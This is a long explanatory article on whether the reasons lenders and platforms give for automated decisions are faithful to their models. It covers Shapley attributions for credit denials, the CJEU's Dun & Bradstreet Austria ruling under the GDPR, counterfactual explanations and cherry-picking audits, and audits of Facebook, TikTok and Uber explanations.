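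The model's errors mattered much less. The researchers had created the data, so they knew the true risks and could repeat the calculation using those instead of the model's estimates. When they kept the same references, the top reason stayed the same for 93 percent of applicants. A bank with an accurate model could therefore still give many people a different main reason by changing whom it compares them with.

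Sudjianto and Burakov describe one applicant, whom they chose because the change was especially large. She had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of a credit limit of about $31,000. When she was compared with random narrow passers, delinquency contributed 1.87 and her revolving credit, such as card balances, contributed −0.07. The similar references had all missed payments too, but used much less of their credit. When she was compared with them, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and delinquency only 0.61.

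In the random comparison, the second-largest contribution, at 0.40, came from the age of her credit file, even though her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The attribution accurately reflected the model, because the researchers had deliberately designed their data so that newer files carry less risk for people who use much of their credit. A notice giving two reasons would have cited the length of her credit history. Since Regulation B doesn't require a lender to say whether a factor's value was too high or too low, she would almost certainly have concluded that her history was too short.

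They also calculated how much each part of her file raised her true risk of default once the rest of the file was known. Delinquency raised it by 2.01 and revolving credit by 1.05. That doesn't make delinquency the right main reason, because a notice must explain the lender's score, and a factor can matter more to the score than to the risk it is supposed to measure.

A bank with a points table must also choose a reference, and the two methods in the official comments can rank different factors first. But if the table only adds points, the bank never has to divide a joint effect between two factors, and each correction changes the score by exactly the points it is worth.

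### Three tests that can disagree

A bank instructed to validate its choice of reasons needs some measure of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues compare several measures, and three of them are enough to show the difficulty.

- Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts the model's behaviour. The tester alters some inputs, uses the attribution to predict how the score will change, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
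- Sufficiency measures whether the named factors are enough to produce the result. The tester keeps those factors, replaces everything else and records how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness measures how much of the result depends on the named factors. The tester replaces only those factors and records how far the score falls. Higher is better.

In the earlier example, the refused applicant's log-odds are 9.5 higher than those of the reference applicant with a long history and low utilization. Replacing her values with his gives these results for three possible notices.

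| Reasons on the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| History, delinquency | 6.5 | 7 |
| History, utilization | 5.5 | 4 |

The procedure's notice, which lists delinquency and inquiries, ranks first on sufficiency because those two factors still add 5.5 when everything else is replaced. A notice that lists history and delinquency keeps only 3, because history adds nothing once utilization is low. The order reverses on comprehensiveness, because replacing history removes the whole joint penalty of 4 and replacing delinquency removes another 3.

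Infidelity gives another result. If the tester changes one factor at a time, the Shapley values predict falls of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, but the actual falls are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so the average squared error is 2. An attribution that lists the actual falls has an error of zero, which makes it more faithful by this measure. But its two highest-ranked factors, history and utilization, do worse than the procedure's choice on both of the other tests.

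Shanklin and colleagues use a model score with four inputs to prove that any two of the three measures can conflict. Two of the inputs can largely substitute for each other. Removing either lowers a score of 20 by only 1 or 2, but removing both lowers it by 19. A tester who changes one input at a time will therefore miss how much the two matter together.

Earlier research, including work by Krishna and colleagues that Shanklin and colleagues cite, had found that measures of faithfulness disagree. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to the word "faithful" being incomplete until someone decides what is being claimed, which comparisons test the claim and how to combine the results. A list of principal reasons could mean that these factors were enough for a refusal, or that the applicant would have scored much better without them. An applicant looking for errors needs the second kind of list.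 Regulators could reasonably ask lenders to state which claim they intend before testing, so that lenders cannot choose it to suit the results.

### How commercial tools performed

The examples so far have known answers because someone invented the model or the data. Lenders buy explanation tools for models whose workings they don't know. Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested such tools on real credit records in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, ran the study with researchers at Stanford's business school. Its funders included JPMorgan Chase, a large lender. The results date from July 2023, so they may not describe the products on sale now.

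Seven companies took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added open-source tools that they set up themselves. Each company explained the same four models, which ranged from a conventional statistical model (logistic regression) to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four companies also supplied models of their own. The data came from a credit bureau and covered a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017.

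With real data, nobody knows the correct list of reasons, so the researchers tested whether each tool did better than a simple alternative. They took the inputs that a tool identified as reasons for a refusal, changed them in the applicant's favour, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they did the same with inputs picked at random and with inputs closely correlated with the identified ones. They also checked whether other applicants with similar values for the identified inputs were likely to be refused.

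Some tools beat both closely correlated inputs and random ones, including on complex models. Others did no better than the correlated inputs, or even the random ones. The weak tools did poorly on simple models too, although the gap between the best and worst tools was wider on complex models. A lender that installs a tool without testing it therefore doesn't know whether the tool's reasons are better than random ones. A lender could run the comparison with random inputs on its own model, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. But a tool can beat random choice and still miss the most important factor.

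The researchers also measured consistency, or whether different tools identified the same inputs. Tools that did well on fidelity, the study's term for faithfulness, mostly gave matching results, while weak tools were more often inconsistent. The good tools' results differed more often on complex models, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers allowed for related inputs. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments that were 30 days late and another might identify payments that were 60 days late, but both amount to "mortgage delinquency". This finding supports the grouping step in the Wells Fargo procedure, provided that the broader reason remains specific enough for an applicant to check.

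The researchers could not test the last step before a notice goes out, when the tools' results are translated into the phrases that lenders send to applicants, because the credit bureau had required them to mask the descriptions of some inputs. Even if a tool finds the right input, the lender might attach the wrong phrase to it, as Massachusetts alleged about the drop-down menus at Earnest.

Blattner and colleagues also asked whether the tools could help lenders reduce racial and other disparities. Some tools identified inputs that accounted for a large part of a disparity, and when the researchers equalized the distribution of those inputs across groups, the disparity shrank considerably. But when they followed companies' recommendations to drop the few inputs that contributed most to the disparity, the models became significantly less accurate without becoming significantly fairer, probably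 because the remaining inputs carried much of the same information.

Automated methods that considered fairness while building the model worked better, producing a range of models with different balances between fairness and accuracy. The researchers did not test every way of reducing disparities, and they did not revise their models repeatedly, as a lender would. Still, the result limits the deterrent effect of explanations, because a lender could remove the variable it was embarrassed to disclose and treat the same groups much as before.

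### Whether a disclosed method is faithful enough

A bank could reply that no list of four reasons can fully describe a complex model, that Regulation B doesn't prescribe one method, and that it chose a reasonable method and can say why. Shanklin and colleagues provide the best support for this defence. They conclude that the setting can justify some choices, such as a reference near the approval line, and that when a lender reports its measure of faithfulness and the justification for it, others can examine both.

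The defence is stronger for baseline Shapley, which makes no copy of the model and so avoids Afroogh and colleagues' objection that a post-hoc explanation relies on an imperfect one. The bank runs the real model on hybrid files, and the attributions describe the resulting scores exactly. Nair and colleagues themselves reject tools that fit a simple model around a single application, because the fit may be poor when the refused and approved applicants are far apart.

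The bank still has to choose among true explanations. In the worked example, delinquency has the largest Shapley value, but correcting utilization alone would reverse the refusal. Dividing joint effects avoids counting the same effect twice, which is sensible when the aim is to account for the whole difference between two scores. But an applicant trying to find an error doesn't need the contributions to add up to that difference. For her, the bank should prioritize the corrections that would change its decision.

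The bank also has to disclose its method to someone who can use the information. An applicant cannot recalculate Shapley values without the model, and the four short reasons in a denial notice leave no room to explain the reference applicant. An examiner with access to the model could use the information, but would need to know which reference applicants and groups of inputs the bank chose, how it treated joint effects and what test it applied. If only the bank's own staff see these choices, the bank again both supplies the information and judges it.

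In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, a bank that could choose between random and similar references after seeing each result would have had two possible top reasons for about a third of the refusals. It could have sent whichever was more convenient, and both would have been calculated correctly. If the bank had to fix its choices before any applications arrived, an examiner could recalculate the reasons in a sample of notices and check whether the bank had kept to those choices.

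## An Austrian phone contract refused on a credit score

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, known as CK in the court papers, spent more than five years trying to find out how the agency had arrived at its assessment. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which is now the main ruling on what the GDPR requires a firm to tell someone in her position.

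### What the agency told her

CK went first to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her her score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, because CK could not work out from that information how it had predicted her behaviour. The court held that the agency should at least have given adequate reasons for withholding more.

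That ruling was final, but CK still had to get it enforced. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, turned her down on the ground that the agency had told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since losing in court. This is direct evidence that an authority can accept an explanation without testing it, even after judges have found it inadequate.

CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert and compared the agency's account with the refusal. According to the information the agency had given CK, including her score, her credit standing was very good. Yet the profile behind the refusal had led to the conclusion that she could not be trusted to pay a bill of €10 a month. This mismatch was noticeable without access to the model, and the court saw clear indications that the agency's information was contrary to the facts.

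It is not known why the two differed. The agency may have honestly described one calculation to CK as using "equal weighting" but given the phone company the result of another. The Court of Justice left it to the Vienna court to establish what had happened and made no finding that the agency had deceived anyone.

The expert drew up a list of what the agency should disclose as a minimum:

- the personal data it had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex
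- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these answers.

A list like this would fit a points table. If the agency used something similar, its model was interpretable but secret, and CK's trouble came from the agency's refusal to show it to her. The case is therefore weak evidence about what firms save by using opaque models. The ruling matters more, because it applies to both opaque models and interpretable ones kept secret.

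### The duty to explain what the firm "actually applied"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The refusal came from CK's phone company, but the Court of Justice had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as the automated decision when the firm receiving it draws strongly on it.

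Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to such a decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the decision's significance and the consequences the firm envisages. Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, therefore concluded that the GDPR created no binding right to an explanation and that Article 15 promised only a general overview of how a system works.

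The Court of Justice took the opposite view, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. Its main argument was that people receive this information so that they can use their rights under Article 22, and someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. The Court also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The word used means "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, "relevant" in the Romanian, and something closer to "important" in the Spanish and Polish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be useful as well as intelligible.

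A firm must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The word "actually" in effect requires a faithful explanation. If CK's two results did differ, the agency also had to explain why, including how it reached the one that counted against her.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process meets this standard. The Vienna expert's list would have failed if the agency had simply handed over the formula, though the ruling doesn't stop a firm from supplying a formula along with a plain account. A firm also can't use the excuse that its system is too complicated to explain. The CFPB had taken the same position on credit denials in its 2022 circular, but that was only guidance, which it later withdrew, whereas the Court of Justice was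 interpreting binding law.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to tell if it was true. It thought the right would otherwise be "meaningless and useless", since any firm could give incorrect information. The Court of Justice answered this question together with two others, and its answer gives her no way to check this. The Court pointed out that another part of Article 15 lets her verify her personal data. CK can therefore check whether the agency has her address right, but she depends on the agency's account, or on an authority willing to test it, to find out whether her address lowered her score.

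### Trade secrets go to the authority

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A firm that believes an explanation would expose its trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must submit the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the particular case and may authorize full or partial disclosure, but the firm must still give the person some explanation.

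An official who holds the formula and CK's file could test the agency's explanation by recomputing her score and comparing the result with the agency's account. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority must check that what the firm says is accurate. The Court of Justice answered only that the authority must decide how much to disclose, so it hasn't required any official to run that test. Data protection authorities have the power to run it, because Article 58 lets them obtain all the information they need for their tasks.

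A firm has to hand over material only once it claims that something is protected. If it sends a short, pleasant and inaccurate explanation and claims no secret, the authority has nothing to weigh. The person has to suspect that something is wrong and complain. CK had good reason to, because a very good score is inconsistent with a refusal. Most people given an inaccurate explanation would have no such clue.

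### The remark about changed data

In one paragraph of the ruling, the Court of Justice suggested that a firm might satisfy the duty by telling the person to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. For profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find such an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This comes close to approving counterfactual explanations.

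Wachter and colleagues had proposed them for exactly this purpose in 2017. Their method searches for a file that resembles the refused person's as closely as possible but gets the score she needed:

minimize over x′, maximize over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

- x is the refused person's file, and x′ is the altered file that the software is looking for.
- f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, and y′ is the score she needs. The squared difference between them is the penalty for missing the target.
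- λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. The software raises λ and searches again until the altered file gets close enough to the target.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two files. For each input k, the software divides the size of the change by MADₖ and adds up the results.
- MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, or how far a typical person's value lies from the median.

Dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation makes changes to different inputs comparable. A €1,000 change in income is small if incomes vary by many thousands, while a change of three children is large. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs, which people find easier to use. The software starts from several random points because a search can get stuck on a poor answer. Different starting points may lead to different counterfactuals,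 which the researchers consider useful.

Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how much the distance measure matters. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and its 941 adjustable weights were already too many for a person to follow. For each of five students, the researchers asked what would have to change for the prediction to be average. With ordinary squared distance, the software gave one student a race of 0.3, although the data allowed only 0 for white and 1 for Black. When the researchers restricted race to those two values, the software proposed a grade average of −1.6 for another student. The measure above gave sensible answers. For example, one Black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5.

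That answer is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. The same network had processed the white students' files, but their counterfactuals changed only their exam scores. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can show that an input mattered but cannot show that another input did not.

### The case for explaining without opening the model

According to Wachter and colleagues, people want an explanation to help them understand why they received a decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change for a better result next time. The researchers think none of this requires knowledge of the model's internal workings. A large neural network may have millions of parameters, and even a perfect description of them would give a refused borrower nothing to act on.

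With a short list of what the decision depended on, she knows which records to check. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but a firm may hold tens of thousands of items about one person. As Wachter and colleagues read the regulation, the firm does not have to say which ones influenced the decision.

How useful this is depends on what happens after she objects. If the firm corrects an error and runs the model again, she may get a different decision. If an employee makes a new decision without the model, an explanation of the first decision won't affect the second. The researchers found both procedures compatible with the wording of Article 22.

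They also argue for counterfactuals over fitting a simple model around one decision. In an example with a single input, the simple model's slope reversed when they changed the range they fitted it over, so whether a person concluded that a higher value helps or hurts would have depended on the range. A counterfactual avoids this by reporting a point where the real model gives the other result.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), a blog post from three months before the ruling, offers a broader defence. It argues that an explanation can simplify and still be truthful. A driver who says the engine died because she forgot the clutch leaves out almost all of the mechanics and is still right. Engineers use Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge would collapse, although it leaves out much of what later physicists discovered. On this view,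 omitting details does harm only when those details affect which change to the input would have altered the outcome.

This is a good answer to the claim that post-hoc explanations are false by nature, but it is less helpful to a firm that has never tested its own explanations. Engineers trust Newtonian physics because they know from long experience where it fails, and the blog post acknowledges that explanation methods sometimes omit a crucial detail. A firm using counterfactuals has little excuse for such errors, because it can run the altered file through the real model before sending the letter.

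### Whether a firm can comply without understanding its model

A firm can produce a counterfactual by running its model on altered files, without anyone at the firm understanding how the model gets from the file to the score. If national courts adopt the Court of Justice's suggestion, a phone company could buy a model that none of its staff understand, add a program that searches for counterfactuals, and send every refused customer a true one-sentence explanation. In that respect, the ruling supports the claim that post-hoc explanations let firms avoid the work of understanding their systems.

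But the suggestion is tentative, since the Court said that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, and it was discussing whether the information is transparent and intelligible. The judgment's previous paragraph required that the person be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used. She can't learn from one counterfactual about income that the firm also used her postcode. Describing how far a change in her data would have altered the result could mean covering every input that mattered, which would satisfy both paragraphs. A firm could still do that with an opaque model, but its letter would be longer and it would have less choice about what to mention.

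The firm also has to know which calculation led to the decision. A counterfactual for the score that the agency disclosed to CK would have been worthless, since that score was already very good. Models change over time, so Wachter and colleagues recommend that firms either compute counterfactuals when they make a decision or keep a copy of the model they used. Either option takes some storage and record-keeping, but probably far less work than rebuilding the model so that people can follow it.

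They acknowledge that counterfactuals are not enough where it is important to understand how a system works, and that they do not provide the statistics needed to detect racial bias. They want research on more general explanations to continue. A firm that cites their paper to justify offering only counterfactuals goes further than they did.

### One refusal with three true explanations

Suppose a phone company adds two points for every €1,000 of yearly income, four points for every year at the same address, and 12 points for living in certain postcodes. It accepts anyone with at least 64 points. An applicant earns €24,000, has one year at her address on file, and lives outside those postcodes. She gets 52 points and needs 12 more. For the distances, suppose the median absolute deviation is €8,000 for income and two years for time at an address.

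| What would have led to acceptance | Distance from her file | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| An income of €30,000 | 0.75 | Look for better pay and apply again |
| Four years at her address | 1.5 | Wait, or check the date on file |
| An address in a favoured postcode | The company must set it | Ask whether the company may treat her area this way |

Each row is true. She would conclude from the first that she earns too little for a phone contract. The second suggests that the company considers her unsettled. She might suspect from the third that the company avoids neighbourhoods like hers, perhaps because of who lives there.

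Suppose she has lived at her address for five years, but the company recorded the wrong moving date. With the right date she would have 68 points. Only the second explanation would lead her to the error. If the company sends the first, she may spend a year seeking a raise when she could have corrected the date with a phone call.

The formula doesn't settle which explanation the applicant should get. Income is closer than time at an address, but the distance to another postcode is undefined if more than half of all applicants live outside the favoured postcodes, because the formula then divides by a median absolute deviation of zero. Somebody at the company has to choose a distance, and could choose either 0.5 or 1 in good faith. The applicant learns about the postcode if they choose 0.5, which puts it first, but not if they choose 1, which puts income first.

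Counterfactuals can also mislead people who follow them. The calculation changes only one input, but if this applicant moved to another city for a job that pays €30,000, she would also lose her four points for time at her address. She would then have 60 points, and the company would refuse her again unless her new postcode was a favoured one. Wachter and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest counterfactuals that change several inputs together. They add that a firm could promise by contract to accept anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set time.

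To avoid choosing among explanations, they propose giving several different ones. In this example the company could easily send all three. But a model with hundreds of inputs may have thousands of counterfactuals, so they also expect a reasonable limit on the number, and somebody must again choose which to send.

### What an auditor can detect

The discussion so far assumes that the company chooses its explanation in good faith. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider could tell if it didn't. In the paper's fictional example, a lender refuses a woman a loan, and she learns that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, waits two years and obtains the loan. She never learns that the lender would have accepted her straight away if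 she had been a man.

Their definition begins with the lender's full procedure, which consists of its models, its methods for generating counterfactuals and its criterion for ranking them. The procedure produces a set of possible explanations for one person's file and ranks them by the criterion, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first (in their notation, if rankₓ(e) > 1, where x is the person's file and e is the explanation she receives). The fictional lender claimed to prefer explanations that change the fewest inputs. The explanation about gender changed one input and the explanation the lender sent changed two, so the lender did not follow the criterion it claimed to use.

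Under this definition, cherry-picking is a departure from the lender's real criterion. The definition would not cover a lender whose actual policy was never to mention gender, because that lender would be following its criterion every time. The researchers deliberately leave aside whether a criterion is fair. That question may matter more to applicants, and a regulator would have to answer it separately.

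Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access for an auditor. An auditor with full procedural access has the lender's stated models, methods, criterion and code, and the random seeds, which are numbers that make a program repeat the same random choices. One with partial access lacks some of this, for instance because the model is private. One with explanation-only access has just the letters, as a journalist might after asking refused applicants to pool theirs.

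They tested the first two levels on census records, using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Their explanation software, DiCE, swaps values at random until the model's prediction changes. The simulated provider avoided any explanation involving sex, marital status or relationship, but told the auditor that it chose whichever explanation was closest to the person's file. The auditor reran the procedure for ten people and found that some of the provider's explanations were not the closest, which revealed that it was selecting them on other grounds.

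The auditor did worse when the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes. Many explanations tie on that criterion, and all those reported for the same ten people looked legitimate. When the auditor checked 100 people, it caught the provider in eight cases. If the true rate is 8 percent, an auditor who samples ten cases at random has about a 43 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 50 cases, the chance falls below 2 percent. A regulator is therefore considerably more likely to catch such a provider if it checks more cases and rejects criteria that produce many ties.

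Hinns and colleagues identify the other problem, which a larger sample does not solve. A provider could look at the possible explanations before stating its criterion. Rerunning the stated procedure shows an auditor that it could have produced the reported explanation, but not what else the provider tried and left out.

An auditor with partial access could not reliably tell a dishonest provider from an honest one by checking whether its explanations were worse on average, for example by requiring more changes. The researchers ran the software with and without the sensitive inputs, using 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanations, and compared the average number of changes across 500 people. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive inputs needed fewer changes. The software stops at the first answer it finds, so a narrower search can lead it to a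 simpler one. Ordinary variation between runs was also often larger than any effect of selecting the explanations.

An auditor who has only the letters can hardly ever detect selection, because almost any explanation could have come from some model and some method. The exception is when the provider claims to use a simple type of model. Even if the model itself stays secret, the letters may then reveal behaviour that no model of that type could produce. Suppose the provider says its model is linear, meaning that it adds up a fixed contribution from each input, but the pooled letters show that an income above €50,000 counts in favour of women and against men. No linear model can do that, so the provider's account must be false.

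These results come mainly from one dataset and one family of software, and no real lender took part. They show how selection could escape notice but don't measure how often firms practise it. The researchers also set the auditor a harder task than many regulators would face. An official with permission to run the model can test whether gender affected a refusal by changing the gender on the file and seeing whether the decision changes, without reconstructing how the lender ranked its explanations. That test works only if the file records gender. A model may still treat women worse through other inputs, and detecting that requires statistics on many applicants.

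Selection is not the only risk, since firms can also make explanations hide unfair treatment, which researchers call fairwashing.

### Fixing the choice in advance

Because detection afterward is so unreliable, Hinns and colleagues want to limit the provider's freedom beforehand. They say providers should disclose their complete procedure, including every setting, the seeds and the amount of computing allowed for the search, stated as a number of steps because a time limit gives different results on different machines. Where a method involves chance, a policy should set the seeds in advance or require results from several seeds. Software developers should make every source of randomness controllable. Auditors should rerun the stated procedure and vary it to see how much the explanations change.

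The researchers' most far-reaching proposal is for regulators to set shared standards in fields such as banking, covering the types of model, the methods, the ranking criterion and the changes that count as feasible. For the phone company above, a standard could set the distance between postcodes, or require the company to report any single change that would reverse a refusal. The company would no longer make these choices, but if the standard ranked explanations badly, every firm would mislead its customers in the same way.

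The Court of Justice set no such standard. It requires firms to explain what they actually applied but doesn't specify how many counterfactuals to give or how to choose them. A company that sent only the sentence about income would have told the truth, and a court might well accept that explanation.

### Two further EU duties

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives lenders an additional duty from November 20, 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer may ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She may also give her point of view and request a review. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive applies even when automated processing is only part of the assessment. It would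 probably not have helped CK, since an ordinary phone contract with monthly payments for a continuing service is not a credit agreement.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses the act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm that uses the system must give the explanation. In a case like CK's, that would be the phone company if it used the agency's system to decide. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and after the ruling in CK's case the GDPR often provides it. Article 86 could matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, because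 the GDPR's Article 22 may not apply then.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 an amending law moved the act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. It is debatable whether the delay covers Article 86. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, which suggests that it now applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so it may not apply yet. Until a court or the legislature settles this, someone refused a contract because of a credit score has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

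## What Facebook, TikTok and Uber told users and drivers

Hinns and colleagues found that an auditor who has only a firm's letters can rarely tell whether the firm selected its explanations. Outsiders can do better if they cause a decision themselves, as researchers did with Facebook and TikTok, because they then know part of what drove it. They can also use the law to make the firm open its records, as drivers did with Uber.

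### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

Ads on Facebook carry a menu entry, "Why am I seeing this ad?", that opens a short explanation. Advertisers pick an audience by attributes such as age, location and interests, or upload a list of people's contact details. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested the explanations by buying ads aimed at volunteers, who had installed a browser extension that collected Facebook's explanation for each ad. Since the researchers had set the targeting themselves, they could check the explanations against it.

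The explanations were often incomplete. Apart from basics such as age and location, Facebook named only one of the attributes the advertiser had combined, and it tended to pick the one most users shared. Suppose a lender wants to reach a million people whom Facebook lists as interested in debt advice, and 950,000 of them also like music. If the lender targets people with both interests, it loses only 5 percent of its audience, and the explanation mentions music but not debt advice. Andreou and colleagues warned that a malicious advertiser could hide discriminatory or sensitive targeting this way.

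Such an explanation is true, since the lender did ask for people who like music. Other explanations were misleading. Facebook sometimes told users that an advertiser "may" have chosen them for an attribute that the researchers had never specified. The word "may" kept the statement from being strictly false, but users could not tell that it was a guess.

The researchers also checked the page where Facebook listed what it had inferred about each user. The entries were often vague about where an inference came from. The page also left out attributes that Facebook had obtained from data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information), so users could not find a broker's mistakes there and correct them.

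Facebook has since changed the feature. In 2019 it began to show more of the interests and categories that had matched a user to an ad, and in 2023 its parent company, Meta, added information about how users' activity feeds its machine-learning models. The 2018 results therefore describe an older version and can't be used as current error rates.

The feature's limited scope is harder to fix. The explanations that Andreou and colleagues tested described the advertiser's choices, but Facebook also decides which members of the chosen audience see an ad. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran US job ads with identical targeting and measured who received them. In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, while ads for lumber jobs reached one that was 90 percent male. An explanation that listed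 the researchers' targeting in full would have been accurate, but it would have left out Facebook's selection of viewers, which produced the difference.

The button also appears on the ad, so only people who see the ad can ask for an explanation. A woman who was never shown the lumber ad cannot use the button to ask why, so the feature is a poor defence against discrimination even when every explanation is faithful.

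### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

TikTok introduced a similar feature for its main feed in December 2022. A user can ask why a video appeared and receive a reason such as her likes, comments or searches, the accounts she follows, or the video's popularity in her region. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) audited the feature in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*.

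The researchers used automated accounts run by a program, which logged everything each account watched, liked, followed and wrote. If an account had never posted a comment, for example, TikTok should not have said it showed the account a video because of the account's comments. Some of the reasons TikTok gave contradicted what the accounts had done.

The explanation was wrong for those videos, and the researchers could establish this without seeing TikTok's code. But counting contradictions gives only the minimum number of unfaithful explanations. Suppose TikTok picked one of four reasons at random for every video, and an account had done three of the four things. Only a quarter of the explanations would contradict the log, although none would reflect how TikTok chose the video. Researchers also can't use the log to check claims about popularity in a region, because the evidence is in TikTok's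 own figures.

Contradictions also don't reveal a motive. TikTok may have sincerely offered explanations it never tested, using a crude rule for writing reasons alongside a recommendation system that works quite differently. And automated accounts don't behave much like people, so they may encounter errors at a different rate than ordinary users do.

A wrong explanation of why a user was shown a dance video does her little harm. But she may act on it, for example by adjusting what she likes or follows to change her feed, and she will be disappointed if this has no effect.

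### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024, sets different explanation duties for ads and recommendations. Article 26 requires a platform to give users meaningful information, directly accessible from the ad, about the main parameters that determined who sees it. Article 27 requires the platform to set out the main parameters behind its recommendations in its terms and conditions, in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

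Article 27 requires TikTok to publish a general description of how its feed works, but not to explain why it shows a user each video. A platform that offers such explanations voluntarily could withdraw them if audits kept finding mistakes. Critics who report mistakes therefore risk losing explanations that outsiders can at least check.

A third rule, Article 17, applies when a platform removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules. The platform must give specific reasons, including the facts it relied on and any use of automated means. This duty is closer to a credit denial notice than the other two are, because the user has lost something and may want to challenge the decision.

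The act also gives outsiders several ways to check what the largest platforms tell users:

- They must keep a public archive of ads that records the main targeting parameters, including any used to exclude people. A researcher can compare an explanation with the archive without buying an ad, although the platform supplies both.
- They must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.
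- Regulators can require them to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommendation systems.
- Approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research and partly for defects in its ad archive. Both actions concern access to evidence, and neither tested whether the reasons users receive are true.

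### Uber drivers ask for reasons

Uber drivers have more at stake than people scrolling through a feed, because Uber can cut off their income by deactivating their accounts. In 2020, drivers backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British union, took the company to court in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Some wanted to know why Uber had deactivated them for alleged fraud. Others asked how it set their pay and allocated rides.

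The Amsterdam District Court's first rulings went in opposite directions. On February 24, 2021, it ruled for the drivers in a case over alleged fraud and breaches of Uber's terms. Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, presents the ruling as a finding of automated decision-making. But Uber had not appeared in court, so the court never tested the drivers' account against the company's. In March, after hearing both sides in other cases, the court accepted that Uber employees had reviewed the fraud signals before deactivating anyone.

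The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that employees' involvement in the deactivations at issue was little more than symbolic. This affected the drivers' right to an explanation as well as their right to a human decision, because the GDPR's duty to explain a decision's logic applies to the automated decisions covered by Article 22. If a nominal review were enough, a firm could avoid both duties by having an employee click "approve".

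The court also ordered Uber to explain how it set pay and allocated rides, including which factors counted and how Uber weighted them. Uber argued that more detail would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court did not accept this as a reason to deny drivers a usable explanation.

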